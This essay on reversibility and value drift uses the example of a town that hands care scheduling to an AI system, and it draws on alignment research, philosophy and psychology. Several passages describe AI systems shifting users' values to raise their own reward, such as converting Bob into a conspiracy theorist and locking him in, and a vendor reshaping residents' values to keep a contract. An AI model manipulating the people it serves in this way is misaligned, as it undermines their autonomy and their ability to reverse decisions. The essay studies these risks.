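After ten years, most of the former carers have probably retired or moved away, so the coordinators hire strangers, who are sometimes late. The changed judge reports that the old service is back and the original judge reports that it isn't, even though they could agree on every fact about the carers and their timetables.

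The two judges would disagree the other way round if the council persuaded the former carers to return and gave them software that got them to each house on time. The original judge would say the old service was back. The changed judge would call it a different service, though they might well like it better. If these two outcomes were the only ones the council could bring about, the change would be reversible by each judge's standard, but no single outcome would count as a return for both.

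Sorting states into groups assumes that if one state is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, then the first is the same as the third. Standards that allow a margin of error don't satisfy this assumption. Suppose the bucket's owner accepts any refill within 2% of the level just before the kick, and the robot kicks the bucket every day. If each refill falls 2% short, the bucket is less than half full after 35 days, although the owner accepted every refill. To prevent this, the owner has to compare each refill with the original level instead of the previous day's.

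### Restoration and compensation

*Restoration* brings the world back to a state in the judge's original group. *Compensation* leaves the world outside that group but gives the judge something it counts as equally good. If residents who miss their old carers would be just as happy with lower fees, the council can compensate them by cutting the fees, but the carers would still be gone.

Whether a replacement restores the earlier state or only compensates for its loss depends on who is judging. *Evaluating irreversible social harms* (Pols and Romijn, 2017) gives the example of someone who breaks another person's escargot tongs and buys new ones. Most people value such tongs only for the job they do, so for them the new tongs restore what was there before. But if the owner inherited the old tongs from her grandmother, the new ones are compensation at best.

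Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's "functional performance". He treats it as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to undo them and how far something else can substitute for what people have lost. Substitutability depends on how much weight one gives to a thing's strict identity and how much to its function. Verbruggen measures how revocable an action is by the cost of undoing it, which changes over time, but only for a given degree of substitutability. Somebody therefore has to set the weights before anyone can work out the cost. Undoing the robot's kick takes a moment's work if only the quantity matters, takes hours of chemistry if the salts matter, and is impossible at any price if the molecules matter.

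Pols and Romijn object that a focus on function can miss what people value in a particular thing. A community may value a sacred grove or an ancestral burial ground for its own sake, and planting new trees or laying out new graves would not replace it. They apply the same criticism to the European Union's No Net Loss policy, which lets people destroy an ecosystem if they offset the lost biodiversity by preserving or increasing it elsewhere. They argue that the birth of one baby does not reverse the murder of another. Their objection is stronger against Verbruggen's definition than against his account of substitutability, which allows for a community that gives identity all the weight.

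Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility, option value and the loss of something distinctive, show what is at stake in this choice. He illustrates option value with the standard example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which a government decides whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest. Suppose logging is worth 10 and the standing forest is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing. The forest's expected value is also 10, so if the government must decide now, logging is as good as keeping the forest. But if it can wait a year and learn the forest's true value, it can keep a forest worth 20 and log a worthless one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. The option to wait is worth 5, less any cost of the delay, and the government loses it by logging at once.

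Sunstein thinks option value suits climate change best, while the second conception suits the extinction of species, which have no real substitute. Someone who values a wild river for its origins and history would not accept an artificial watercourse in its place, however well it carried water and fish. Sunstein stresses that such things are not infinitely valuable, as people give up some of them for others all the time. But someone who agrees to accept money for the river can still regard its loss as irreversible, because they need not think the money replaces it.

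American courts make a related distinction when they decide whether to halt a project until a case is over. They normally halt one only if the harm would be "irreparable", and one test is whether money could make up for the harm later. In a 1987 case about oil exploration in Alaska, the Supreme Court refused to presume that environmental harm is always irreparable, but said that money can seldom remedy it adequately. Sunstein reads the second remark as implicitly recognizing that some losses have no equivalent in money.

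Value drift can change whether a loss counts as replaceable. For example, a resident who once found her carer irreplaceable may come to accept a stranger in the carer's place.

Some definitions of reversibility don't require a return to the earlier state. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible if a society can stop developing and deploying it and can undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. The society may keep the technology's benefits, so the town could cancel the AI contract, keep the better timekeeping and still count as having reversed the change. A judge has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and residents who no longer mind losing their familiar carers would not include that loss.

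## When the judge is part of what has changed

Once a judge has said what would count as the old rota and how good it would be, someone still has to decide whether to bring it back. In the town, that decision belongs to residents who have lived with the AI-run service for ten years. Estimating how likely they are to bring the rota back requires tracking what they value as well as who visits them.

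### A state with two parts

An ordinary Markov decision process scores every step by a single, fixed standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the model to people whose standards change, sometimes because of the AI system that serves them. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* describes each moment by a pair, (s, θ). Here s is the state of the world, and θ (theta) is the "cognitive state" of the person judging it, which includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both parts at once, with probabilities that depend on the current pair and the action:

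T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores every possible step. The same step can therefore have different scores under different θ. A punctual visit from a stranger might score −5 by the values residents held at the start and +5 by the values they hold now.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 when he is in his natural state and at +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. In each state, he applies that score even to times when he would be in the other state, so no way of running the system is best by both of his standards.

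Carroll and colleagues wrote mainly about individuals, but they suggest that θ could also stand for the combined preferences of a group, such as residents who decide by vote. A change in θ is not always value drift. A resident who votes against the old rota because she now wrongly thinks it would double her fees has changed her beliefs, but perhaps not her values. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in what a person wants, but they add that current methods of learning preferences do not separate the two. Counting votes does not separate them either. In what follows, θ changes only when residents' values do.

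### Outer return and full return

Call the pair at the start (s₀, θ₀). An *outer return* brings the world back to s₀, whatever has become of the judge. A *full return* brings back both s₀ and θ₀. After ten years, the town could be in any of four situations:

| World | Judge | In the town | Kind of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | Restored | The coordinators are back, and residents value familiar carers as they used to | Full |
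| Restored | Changed | The coordinators are back, and residents miss the punctual visits | Outer only |
| Changed | Restored | The AI system still runs the rota, and residents want their old carers | None, but residents want one |
| Changed | Changed | The AI system still runs the rota, and residents prefer it | None, and residents want none |

The council can use its records and trained staff to bring about an outer return by restoring the old rota. This alone might please nobody, because the residents who would have enjoyed the old rota now have different values and think the service has become worse. If residents want their old carers while the AI system is still running, they are worse off by their own standards than if they had come to prefer the system, but they are also the most likely to choose to go back.

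Every full return is also an outer return, so a full return is never easier to reach than an outer one. It also requires a standard for when values count as the same, since nobody's values come back in every detail. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as having layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A resident may have come to want punctual visits from day to day while still caring just as much about being looked after by people who know her. She has changed if the standard includes her daily wants, but not if it covers only her abstract values.

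Restoring the world may also change the judge. Residents who got to know their carers again might come to value them again. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more after they have chosen it, mainly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. This effect could help a town settle back into its old rota, but it could equally have helped residents settle into the new one.

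Even a full return may not last. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. Suppose he becomes a poet, gives it up, and then his old ambition comes back. He has made a full return, but unless he remembers how it went, he has the same reason to become a poet as before.

### What the judge in charge would do

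The reachability formula assumes a controller who wants to return, since Krakovna and colleagues derive it from an agent rewarded only for reaching the target state. Planning research relies on the same idea. Under the definition Canonaco and colleagues use, an action is irreversible only if no policy offers even a possible way back, so an action doesn't count as irreversible if such a policy exists, even if nobody would ever follow it.

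This is a sensible assumption for checking whether an agent has destroyed an option, but the residents who accepted the council's promise also needed to know whether anyone would use the option. To estimate that, one can replace the best available policy with the one that the judge then in charge would follow:

R_judge(s, θ; Y) = E[γ^N], where a judge with the current values θ chooses each action

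Y is the set of pairs that count as a return. For an outer return it contains every pair in which the world is in s₀, and for a full return it contains only (s₀, θ₀). N is again the number of steps until the return. The judge's policy is one of those the standard formula compares, so R_judge can never be higher than R. The difference between them shows how much a claim of reversibility depends on somebody wanting to go back.

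Two papers on agents that learn by trial and error come close to this idea. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) distinguishes an action's reversibility under the best policy from its reversibility under a given policy. Its method trains a system to put observed events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible has probably happened between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps a running score for each action, which moves towards 1 if the agent gets back to the earlier state within a fixed number of steps and towards 0 otherwise. Because both methods learn from what agents actually did, they may treat closing a door that nobody bothers to reopen as irreversible, like breaking a vase. That is a weakness when measuring what agents could undo, but it helps when predicting whether the town will go back.

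### The review after ten years

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the council can restore the old rota with certainty, so the earlier doubts about recruiting don't apply. Residents all share the same values, and each year there is a 10% chance that they all convert to preferring the AI-run rota, after which they never convert back. The council holds a single review after ten years, and residents bring back the old rota only if they still hold their original values. Delay does not matter, so γ is 1.

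At the review, the reachability of an outer return is 1, whatever residents want. The chance that they still want it is the chance that they have gone ten years without converting:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

So there is a 65% chance that the town will keep the AI-run rota, even though it could certainly restore the old one. If residents have not converted, restoring the old rota is a full return. If they have, no policy brings θ₀ back, so a full return is impossible unless somebody has saved the earlier judge, as developers can do with some AI systems.

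The result of the review depends heavily on its date. The probability that residents would still want the old rota is 0.90 after one year, 0.53 after six and 0.48 after seven. An early review is more likely to match the original judge's answer, but residents would have less experience of the AI-run rota to judge it by.

The assumption that residents never convert back is probably the most doubtful. Suppose instead that after a conversion they have a 5% chance each year of returning to their original values. If p is the chance that they hold those values in one year, the chance for the next year is 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p). This gives 0.46 after ten years and 0.34 after thirty, compared with 0.35 and 0.04 if residents never convert back. A conversion also no longer rules out a full return. If the council held a review every year from the tenth year on, residents would eventually vote for the old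 rota, though after a conversion they would take twenty years on average to convert back.

How long such changes last is an empirical question. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured the values of 200 American adults while they wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, some talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything, and did not mention any values in the instructions.

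People who had talked with a chatbot gave more weight to their own interests, and less to their relations with others, than the control group did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI.

This counts against treating every measured shift as permanent, but Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active in a particular judgment from a person's underlying values, which usually change slowly over years. A ten-minute conversation can change the values active in a judgment but reveal little about how ten years of using a service would affect someone's underlying values. Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a single 30-minute exercise aimed at changing people's values still had detectable effects four weeks later.

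### Why the pair does not settle whose values count

One proposal for solving the problem of the changed judge is to put θ into the state. The model could then use a single reward function that includes residents' values as one more fact about the town, like the number of carers. Carroll and colleagues consider this proposal in an appendix and argue that it can be read in two ways.

On one reading, each step should be scored by the values the person holds at that step. This gives an answer, but it is a contestable moral position that the model doesn't require. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 by his natural standard, and each later one scores 100 by his new standard. If the system runs for three steps or more, the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases in which one set of values can replace another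 but never the reverse. If the average score under the new values can be higher than any average possible under the original ones, a system that is scored this way and plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. An AI-run rota scored on residents' current satisfaction could similarly raise its score by making them easier to satisfy.

On the other reading, the single reward function doesn't specify which values score each step, so the question of whose values should count remains unanswered. A council could record the pair for every year since it bought the system and still not know whether to score the return by θ₀ or by residents' current values.

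Carroll and colleagues show that, for any rule that scores a whole history, one can build an ordinary decision process with the same best policies. The state includes the history, and the only reward is the rule's score, given at the end. They compare eight such rules, but because the construction works for any rule, it cannot be used to decide which one is right.

Another example shows why the structure of the model may not be enough to choose a rule. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Her case has the same states, actions, probabilities and scores as Bob's, but many people would side with the original judge in Bob's case and with the changed one in Diana's. A rule based only on the structure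 would therefore contradict their judgment in one of the two cases.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model leaving out whatever makes the cases different, but they think it would be very hard in practice to learn everything relevant from people and include it. The ten-year calculation has the same limit. It gives a 65% chance that residents will no longer want the old rota, and would give the same figure whether they had been worn down, like Bob, or had discovered something better, as Diana perhaps did.

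### Lock-in

A change is *locked in* if a route back exists but nobody in charge would take it, now or later, so R is above 0 and R_judge is 0. If a change is irreversible in the ordinary sense, both measures are 0. In the original illustration, the AI-run rota is locked in as soon as residents convert, unless they have a 5% chance each year of converting back and the council keeps holding reviews.

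Bob's case shows how an AI system can cause lock-in even when the person would quickly change back without its influence. He returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing for one step. But suppose its designers learned what he wants after he had become a conspiracy theorist. The system will then keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest it will convert him again. Asking him regularly what he wants may not help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and distinguish it from "value lock-in", which usually refers to whole societies.

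In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study lock-in among large groups of people. They define it as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. This fits the definition above, because once the alternatives have no supporters, nobody is left to vote for going back. They hypothesize that AI models learn opinions from people, repeat them with added authority and then learn them again from the people they have influenced.

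Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements of it. The AI pools everyone's current opinions and reports the result, and people take its report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

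(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If it is 1.1, old confidence grows by a tenth on every round trip, while new measurements add only a steady amount of evidence, so early errors eventually outweigh everything people measure later. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. Each person could still find the truth by ignoring the AI and averaging their own measurements, but has no apparent reason to.

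Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that argued about four topics from an online debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", an AI model that got its opinions from the agents. On all four topics, the agents ended up close together near one extreme. In one run, their average position moved from the middle of the scale to about 0.9 out of 1. But the experimenters had told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation shows how a loop could produce lock-in but doesn't measure how often people behave this way.

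Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT models on a public website over about a year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned and measured their variety, concentrating on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. If AI models feed people's own ideas back to them, this variety should fall over time, and faster whenever the site switches to a version trained on newer human data.

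The results were mixed. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version switches, though other measures gave unclear results for one of them. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of the analysis suggested a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence because something else may have changed on the same dates. What people type into a chatbot is also an indirect sign of what they value, and a narrower range of topics does not show that users would refuse to go back to their earlier views.

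Later experiments have tested parts of the hypothesis. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that conversations with AI models moved people's opinions by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on one set of political questions and 1.30 on another. The changes resembled those in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue in depth before answering again. They did not simply entrench what people already thought. Rahman and colleagues found that chatbot users' values all moved in a similar direction without becoming detectably more alike. Neither experiment tested the full loop, because neither included the step in which an AI model learns from the people it has influenced.

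An AI system can also lock in the values that people started with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose personal AI assistants pull them towards a stored picture of their values, while experience pulls them towards values that suit their present circumstances. In a simplified example with only these two influences, people start at 0 on a scale of values, and new circumstances make 1 the best position. At each step, they move a tenth of the remaining way towards 1 and three tenths of the way towards the assistant's picture. If that picture stays at 0, they get stuck at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. If the assistant keeps updating it, even slowly, they eventually reach 1.

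Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not it suits their circumstances, so both the person and the assistant can become poorly suited to those circumstances while the person remains content. The model assumes that some set of values is best for each situation, which few people would accept for a choice between familiar carers and punctual ones. If the town's AI system held residents to the values they had in the first year, they would be more likely to want the old rota at the review, but also less able to change their minds for good reasons.

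## Original or changed judge: the arguments for each

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should regard the man who asks as only his later self. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the gift.

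The young Russian's wife could revoke the gift with a signature, so it is reversible. The dispute is about whether to honour the request of the original judge, who asked her to refuse, or the changed judge, who wants her to agree. Siding with the original judge doesn't always mean favouring reversal. The town's original judge would go back to the old rota, but the young Russian, who is the original judge in his case, wants the gift to stand.

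Parfit thinks most people believe that someone who has received a promise can always waive it while of sound mind. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, the friend may still refuse, but only because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. Nothing clouds the landowner's judgment; he has just stopped being a socialist. Parfit concludes that his wife can think herself still bound only if she believes that, in some sense, she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married, whom the middle-aged landowner has replaced.

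The wife's reasoning fits what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, and these can be strong or weak. The wife can divide her husband's life into successive selves, as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond these connections, and it holds completely or not at all. Parfit claims that the Complex View makes the wife's reasoning more plausible, but not that it proves her right.

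In *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), Simon Beck argues that the reasoning undermines its own conclusion. Parfit also holds that people can bind only their present selves by a promise. If the landowner is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the landowner's inheritance. The wife has probably changed too in some twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her. If she is still enough the same person to be bound by it, her husband may also be enough the same person to release her. Beck adds that if a change of self is like a death, she is the young man's widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife.

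Dividing people into selves thus weakens both judges' claims. The original judge needs an argument that works even if the same people hold different values at different times.

### The case for the original judge

The council's promise suggests such an argument:

1. Residents agreed to the change on terms, and one of the terms was that they could go back.
2. The people who set the terms determine what the terms mean.
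3. If the changed judge ranks the outcomes, anyone who can alter the judge can obtain the ranking they want.
4. So the values that residents held at the start should decide whether going back is better.

One objection to the appeal to agreed terms is that the past should not rule the present. Residents set the terms for their own benefit, and people may normally give up a benefit they no longer want. The agreement stops the council from abandoning the old rota on its own authority, but it doesn't stop residents from releasing the council. The young Russian foresaw this and made his wife promise to ignore any release, but the residents asked for no such promise. Still, each resident can give up only her own claim. If one resident still wants her old carer, her neighbours' change of mind doesn't cancel the council's promise to her.

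The original residents have a good claim to say what their terms meant, and so whether a rota of strangers would fulfil the promise. But people can know what they meant by a service without knowing whether it is the better one. When the original residents ranked the two rotas, they had experienced only one and had merely heard about the other, so a month of punctual visits might have changed their ranking.

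The danger of someone altering the judge remains even if residents release the council freely. A company that wants to keep its contract could spend ten years teaching residents to value whatever its system does well, and then win an honest vote. But experience also shaped the residents' original values, since they had spent years with coordinators who made an effort to send familiar faces. Their grandparents, whose families cared for them at home, might have disliked both rotas. So it can seem arbitrary to judge the change by the values residents held when the council bought the system.

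A defender of the original judge can reply that this was the last year in which the AI-run rota could not have shaped anyone's values, which makes it a sensible date for judging this change. The reply is weaker if the council hands over a tenth of the visits each year. Each step then has its own original judge, the residents who agreed to it, and after the first step, the earlier steps have already influenced those residents' values.

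Even with a clear starting date, the danger of tampering is mainly a reason to distrust the changed judge, and it doesn't show that the original judge ranked the two rotas correctly. The danger applies equally to residents whom the company misled and residents who learned something. Telling them apart requires looking at how their values changed.

### The case for the changed judge

The residents of the tenth year will wait at home for the carers, and restoring the old rota might please none of them. This is a strong argument, but it applies to everyone who lives with the result, and the changed judge may be only one of them. If the landowner's wife revokes the gift, the peasants go without land they still want.

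The changed residents have also known both services, except those who first needed care in the sixth year and have known only the AI-run rota. Residents who have known both have experience that the original judge lacked, but they may approve of the new service only because it has changed them.

In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring and was happy. As "Old Person", he had wanted not to acquire the preferences he was later glad to have as "New Person". Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

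A comparison with a second town shows when experience of both states would help. Suppose that a neighbouring town moved in the opposite direction ten years ago, from punctual strangers to familiar carers who sometimes come late. If its residents now prefer familiar carers, people in both towns approve of whichever service they have now, which mostly shows that people get used to things. If residents of both towns prefer punctual visits, the preference doesn't depend on which service came last, and the changed judge's ranking is much better evidence. But the council has only one town, and its residents have had the two services in only one order.

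### Advance directives and dementia

This dispute is most developed in medical ethics, where it concerns advance directives, the instructions people leave for when they can no longer make their own medical decisions. Someone may write that she doesn't want her life prolonged if she develops dementia, then develop it and seem content.

Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, retells the best-known case, from Ronald Dworkin's book *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student met Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing everything except palliative treatment if she developed dementia. He would follow the directive even if she now caught an infection that doctors could easily cure.

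Dworkin had already set out the basis for this view in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), which considers two explanations of why others should respect a person's decisions. On the *evidentiary* view, people usually know their own interests best. This would give a directive little weight, because people are poor judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because autonomy also protects decisions that people know to be against their own interests, such as smoking while wishing they didn't, or giving up a treatment so that somebody else can have it. On the *integrity* view, which he prefers, autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. A directive is then a decision about what kind of life to have led, and a person can make it without having experienced dementia.

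Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one, then pleads for blood when he needs it. If the man is competent, Dworkin would give him the transfusion, even if everyone expects him to be appalled the next day. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled once he recovered, Dworkin would withhold it. Dworkin infers that a later wish cancels an earlier decision only if the person can still make a fresh autonomous decision. He calls the authority of the earlier decision *precedent autonomy*.

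Dworkin accepts that this has "austere consequences". If a demented patient pleads for treatment that his directive forbids, his right to autonomy requires his doctors to refuse. Dworkin allows that they may be unable to refuse, or may have other good reasons to treat him, but says they would then be violating his autonomy. He also limits precedent autonomy to people who made a decision with such circumstances in mind, so a family's guess about what the patient would have wanted isn't enough.

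According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision can affect only the present and the future. She thinks it may be unfortunate that the patient's past interests went unfulfilled, but mistreating the current patient cannot put that right. Dworkin answers by distinguishing *experiential* interests from *critical* ones. A child's interest in playing with dolls is experiential, and satisfying it makes no sense once the adult no longer enjoys dolls. A sailor's interest in the survival of his wooden boat is critical, and people can serve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's earlier wish not to live with dementia would likewise remain one of her interests, even though she no longer understands it.

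Dresser also argues that severe dementia may break the psychological connections that make someone the same person, in which case Margo's directive governs somebody else. Her *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) concludes only that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death.

Agnieszka Jaworska accepts Dworkin's idea of a threshold but argues that he puts it in the wrong place. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she disputes his claims that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. Acting autonomously takes two abilities, to hold values and to put them into practice, and dementia can destroy the second before the first. Jaworska's encyclopedia entry describes a patient who once prized independence above everything and refused in advance to have her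 life prolonged with Alzheimer's disease. In the middle stages, she no longer cares about independence but still values her family. She is too confused to act on that value by herself, so Jaworska would have someone else act on it for her. Her present interest in living then prevails over the directive.

Seana Shiffrin's view sets the threshold lower still. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets it, a patient's present wishes can override her past ones as long as she can make choices and have preferences, even if those choices and preferences no longer express any values.

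These philosophers disagree about how much ability a patient must keep for her present wishes to prevail, but the town's residents have lost none of it. They can form values, act on them and change their minds. Dworkin holds that an earlier decision stands only if the person did not change her mind while still in charge of her life, so he would let competent residents give up the old rota. His argument, a leading defence of the original judge in medicine, therefore supports the changed judge in the town. For the same reason, it would let the Russian landowner ask for his estates back.

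Dworkin leaves one possible exception in his discussion of mild dementia, where he suggests that a patient may have lost the capacity for autonomy if her choices contradict one another, or "perhaps" if they depart radically from the values of her earlier life. If a radical departure were enough by itself, the landowner's change of politics might disqualify him. But any sincere conversion would then disqualify the convert, which is hard to reconcile with Dworkin's idea that people are free to shape their own lives. The original residents therefore can't rely on precedent autonomy, and their best remaining argument is that somebody may have altered the judge.

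### Big decisions and transformative experience

Ullmann-Margalit approaches the conflict from the other end, when a person still has to decide. In *Opting*, an earlier essay, she argues that ordinary decision theory suits decisions of middling size, and she uses *opting* for certain big personal decisions outside its range. Opting has four features:

- The choice will transform the person's central beliefs and desires.
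- It is irrevocable.
- The person knows both of these things when choosing.
- The rejected option stays with the person afterwards, as a measure of how life has turned out.

Ullmann-Margalit argues that, apart from the usual obstacles to going back, the very idea of it may be meaningless if the choice has changed the person who would return. Someone who moved abroad can fly home, but if her values have changed too, the return is only outward. Emigration is a realistic example, since research by the psychologist Anat Bardi, cited in Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, suggests that emigrants' values shift to fit those of their new society.

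On the usual account, people choose rationally when they pick the option that best satisfies their desires, given their beliefs. Opting replaces those beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls the person's "rationality base", with new ones that nobody can foresee. However carefully the original judge chooses, they have to use a standard that the choice will remove, and the changed judge will assess the result by one that didn't yet exist.

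Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting from *converting*, in which people feel that they have no choice, and *drifting*, in which they make a series of small decisions without noticing that together these amount to a big one. The difference probably affects how well a changed judge can compare going back with staying. Someone who opted still measures her life against the one she rejected. A convert typically condemns the old life, and a drifter may never have compared the two lives. If the council moved one street at a time to the AI-run rota, residents could become changed judges by drifting.

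For opting, she suggests breaking the decision into small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before emigrating. This gives the original judge some of the experience it lacks. But each step may also change the judge a little. A couple who have lived together for two years will assess marriage with values shaped by those years. To avoid drifting, they would have to keep in mind where the steps are leading and what they wanted at the start.

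L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience focuses on what people can't know in advance. According to Oxford University Press's (2021) summary, her view is that there may be no satisfactory reasons for making a transformative choice, at least on some common assumptions, including parts of standard decision theory. Her main example is becoming a parent. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she says this choice can still be rational, but people who have never had a child can't make it rationally by imagining what having their child would be like and then assigning values to what they imagine.

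If Paul is right, the original residents' ranking of the two rotas was partly a guess, to the extent that living with punctual strangers is an experience of this kind, though it may be a much smaller one than parenthood. Rushton adds that refusing all such experiences also changes people. Someone who decides in her early twenties never to take the risk will still be a different person in middle age. The town's residents would also have changed over ten years with the old coordinators, so turning down the AI system would not have preserved the original judge.

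Ruth Chang replies in *Transformative Choices* that the cases Paul and Ullmann-Margalit describe raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. Even if she is right, this may not settle which judge should rank the return. If, under the standard theory, people should act on the preferences they have when they choose, then the original judge should rank the return when the council buys the system, and the changed judge should rank it at the review.

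### How well people foresee their own change

People who accept a change because they could go back often assume that they would still want to. Several psychologists have tested how well people predict what they will want later.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports answers from more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a French television programme. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the predictions of people of each age with the recollections of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. Studies of personality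 (7,519 people) and preferences (7,130 people) had the same result.

The recollections might have been wrong instead of the predictions. To check, the researchers used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They scored how closely each pair of measurements agreed, with higher scores meaning less change. The Americans' two measurements scored 0.52. In the French sample, present and remembered personality scored 0.51, while present and predicted personality scored 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

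A fourth study asked 170 people about concerts. One group said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. The other group would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. If people overpay for a future chance to satisfy present tastes, residents may also have overvalued the promise that they could return to their old rota.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the researchers had not followed anyone from prediction to outcome. The American survey they used as a check had a different personality test, and the study of values had no check. He also thought the concert comparison unfair, since people asked about a former favourite may have seen the band often or disliked its later albums.

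Another objection, which Berreby reports from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, is that people can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose that each of someone's five favourites, such as her favourite food and music, has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. She predicts no changes because each favourite is more likely to stay the same. On average two will change, although she has made no mistake. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and again people predicted less change than others remembered. Ellenberg's objection does not apply to that result, but the result still depends on memory.

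Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, analysed three surveys of the same 2,390 American adults, taken about nine years apart. Only 36% had expected too little change in their life satisfaction, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same surveys and found that people did underestimate change on average. They compared people to the lifts in a skyscraper, because each person's satisfaction keeps changing while the population's average hardly varies.

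Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* that the direction of change matters as well as its size. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's satisfaction changed by an average of 0.97 points in either direction, while they had predicted a change of 0.82. With direction included, they had expected 0.26 points more improvement than they got. People can thus underestimate how much they will change while overestimating how much they will improve. Life satisfaction isn't a value, so these figures are weak evidence about residents' preferences, but the distinction between size and direction also matters for value drift.

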